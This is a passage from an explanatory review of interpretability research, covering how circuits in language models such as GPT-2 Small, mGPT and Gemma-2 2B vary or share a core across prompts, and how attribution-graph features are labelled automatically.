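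Each cluster's representative is the circuit with the smallest average distance to the others in the cluster. Unlike the centre of a PCX cluster, it is the explanation of a real prompt, so it can't combine parts that never occur together. But it may still differ from other circuits in its cluster, and the average distance doesn't show where.

The two representatives for GPT-2 Small share many signals. They differ most clearly in the input to a layer 9 attention head that copies the recipient's name to the output. When the recipient comes second, as Kelly does in a sentence about "Jack and Kelly", four earlier heads mark the name with a signal that the researchers' automated method described as "second item in a parallel pair". When the recipient comes first, this signal can't identify the name, and the head relies on more general cues about repeated or parallel structure. A circuit that listed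 only components would include the same head for both kinds of prompt and wouldn't show this difference.

The researchers found a similar pattern in mGPT, a multilingual model. Its circuits for English, Spanish, French and Portuguese prompts clustered first by the order of the names and then by language. The model used many of the same components in every language, but some signals were specific to one language.

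### How many signals have a clear description

Franco and colleagues had a language model read text excerpts in which a signal was strong and write a short description of the signal. A language model then judged whether the description fitted each of these excerpts and some random ones. They counted a signal as interpretable if the judge accepted its description significantly more often for the excerpts with a strong signal than for the random ones.

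| Model | Signals tested | Interpretable | Median accuracy of the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 13,406 | 63% | 0.70 |
| Pythia-160M | 15,316 | 50% | 0.65 |
| Gemma-2 2B | 22,223 | 31% | 0.60 |

For comparison, the median accuracy for SAE features in earlier work was 0.76. A description only has to do better than chance to count as "interpretable", which is a fairly low standard. In Gemma-2 2B, the judge's median recall was 0.80 but its median precision was only 0.58, so it often accepted descriptions for random excerpts too. This would happen if many descriptions were too broad.

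All the signals came from IOI prompts, while the excerpts came from a general collection of text. A description may therefore fit what a signal usually carries but not what it carried in the circuit. Excerpts from another collection might also suggest a different description, as with BERT's neuron 221. Franco and colleagues call their interpretations suggestive but not conclusive. Their evidence that circuits form families is stronger, because the clustering uses the signals and not the descriptions.

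### A shared core of features

*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) puts more emphasis on what circuits have in common. Its method, Concept-Targeted Attribution, uses attribution graphs to explain why a model represents a concept internally, instead of why it produces a token. As in TCAV, a linear classifier, here called a probe, provides a direction for a concept such as toxicity. The concept's score is the dot product of this direction with the residual stream, and the graph traces which features raised the score on a given prompt.

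The two kinds of graph can differ greatly for the same prompt. In Gemma-2-2B, removing features found only in the toxicity graph cut the average toxicity score from 103 to 41 but never changed the next token. Removing features found only in the ordinary graph changed the next token every time and left the average score at 102. An explanation of the next token can therefore leave out what the model detected in the prompt.

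Palit and colleagues then compared the graphs of 100 prompts for each of four concepts: toxicity, sentiment, reasoning and truthfulness. The graphs differed at the periphery, but the features that best predicted the concept's score appeared 6 to 21 times as often as a random feature. The researchers conclude that many circuits share a core. This core was clearest for toxicity and sentiment, and weaker for reasoning, where the useful features varied more between prompts.

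The ratio overstates how universal the core is. One of the two main toxicity features, which responds to insults about people's intelligence, appeared in only about half of the graphs. A random feature is also a weak baseline, because most of a transcoder's features are inactive on any given prompt. A feature can recur because the prompts share a subject. The most informative sentiment feature appeared in 87 of 100 cases, but it was almost equally active on positive and negative film reviews, so it probably detects that the text is a review.

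How researchers combine prompts also affects which features look central. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) scores each feature on several phrasings of the same fact and combines the scores with a power mean:

combined score = (average of score^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Suppose one feature scores 1 on all four phrasings, and another scores 4 on one phrasing and 0 on the rest. Both have an ordinary average of 1. With ρ = ½, which favors features that recur, they get 1 and 0.25, so the recurring feature would go in the core. With ρ = 2, which favors a strong response to any one phrasing, they get 1 and 2, so the other feature would rank higher.

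### Whether the results conflict

Circuits can share a core and still fail on other variants of their own task, because a few features can recur in every circuit while most of each circuit changes. Suppose ten prompts each have a graph of 100 features, of which five are in every graph and 95 are unique to that prompt. Each core feature appears in ten times as many graphs as any other feature, but the five together make up only 5% of each graph.

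Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, measured this kind of overlap in five models and six tasks. For each prompt, they took the 10% of units that contributed most as the circuit. They identified the units that appeared in at least half of a task's circuits, and calculated how much of each circuit these common units covered. The median coverage was 88.6% when the units were whole attention heads and MLP blocks, and 3.9% when they were individual MLP neurons. In Gemma-2-2B, circuits made of SAE features were only slightly more consistent than those made of neurons.

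Circuits of whole components are therefore stable across prompts, but they reveal little about a particular task. Switching off a task's own components lowered its accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than switching off another task's components. For neurons, the difference was 29.4 points. The neurons that recurred were important to their task, even though they made up so little of each circuit. This fits Palit and colleagues' description of a small core and a changing periphery.

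The studies also explain different things. Palit and colleagues' core concerns a concept's internal score, whereas Rai and colleagues and Franco and colleagues explain the model's answers. The measurements are compatible but support different expectations about whether explanations generalise across prompts. Palit and colleagues take the core as a sign that causal claims about a concept generalise beyond individual prompts. But their experiments removed features chosen separately for each prompt, so they don't show that the core alone would produce the score on a new prompt. Rai and colleagues tested their circuits on new kinds of prompt, and most pairs failed in at least one direction.

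Part of the disagreement may also come from the methods. Li and Subramani compared two ways of scoring components, one based on integrated gradients and one on LRP. For the same task, the circuits from the two methods overlapped by 0.23, on a scale where 1 means identical. With integrated gradients alone, the circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56. Changing the method therefore changed the circuit more than changing the task did, so comparing circuits from different studies gives only weak evidence about whether the models work differently.

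### Labelling the nodes automatically

Comparing many attribution graphs is practical only if people don't have to label each one by hand. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) let anyone generate graphs for several openly available models, with an interface hosted by Neuronpedia. A graph for a short factual prompt may still have thousands of features, and an experienced person may need about two hours to read it.

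*Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2026) automates the grouping of features into supernodes. For a prompt such as "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", a language model writes four or five related prompts. The method measures where each feature is most active in these prompts and applies fixed rules to assign it one of four roles: detecting one word, detecting a family of related words, responding to a relationship, or promoting a word in the output. Features with the same role and name form a supernode.

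The additional prompts can correct a misreading based on one prompt alone. In the Dallas prompt, one feature was most active on "is", so it looked like a detector for that word. In the other prompts, it was active on "is", "the" and "as" when they came just before "capital", which is why the method labelled it "Say (capital)".

For the Dallas graph, the method placed 458 of 1,182 features in eight supernodes, while human annotators had placed 21 features in five. The automatic supernodes accounted for 53% of the influence from input to output, compared with 30% for the human ones, but they contained about 20 times as many features.

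Birardi and Paulo tested the labels by trying to change the model's answers to "Austin". They suppressed the features labelled as belonging to another state and amplified those for Dallas, Texas and Austin. This worked for 40 of the 49 other states with the automatic labels for the Dallas graph, for 38 with the human labels, and for none with random features. The difference of two states is negligible, and the comparison concerns only the Dallas labels, because the automatic method supplied the labels for the other states in both cases.

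The results varied widely when the researchers tested other pairs and subjects:

| Subject | Successful swaps | With random features |
|---|---|---|
| Capitals of US states | 72.8% | 0.7% |
| Authors of books | 77.8% | 0.0% |
| Founders of companies | 41.7% | 7.6% |
| Painters | 18.9% | 1.1% |

In these figures, a swap counts as successful if any of seven combinations of features worked, after a search for the best strength. The success rates are therefore higher than a single attempt would give. The random features had the same advantages, so the labels clearly carry information. All the experiments used one model, English prompts and facts that take two steps to recall. The low rate for painters could come from the labels, the graphs or the transcoder, and the researchers couldn't tell which without human labels for comparison.

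The labels also apply only to a family of similar prompts. A polysemantic feature's label describes its role in the Dallas prompt and its variations, and the feature may need another label elsewhere. *ADAG* (2026) extends automatic labelling from one prompt to a dataset. It groups features into 64 supernodes by their attributions across a set of questions about capitals, then describes what activates each supernode and what it promotes. Researchers already understood the circuit behind these questions well from reading graphs by hand, so it is a useful first test, but an easier one than a task whose mechanisms nobody knows.
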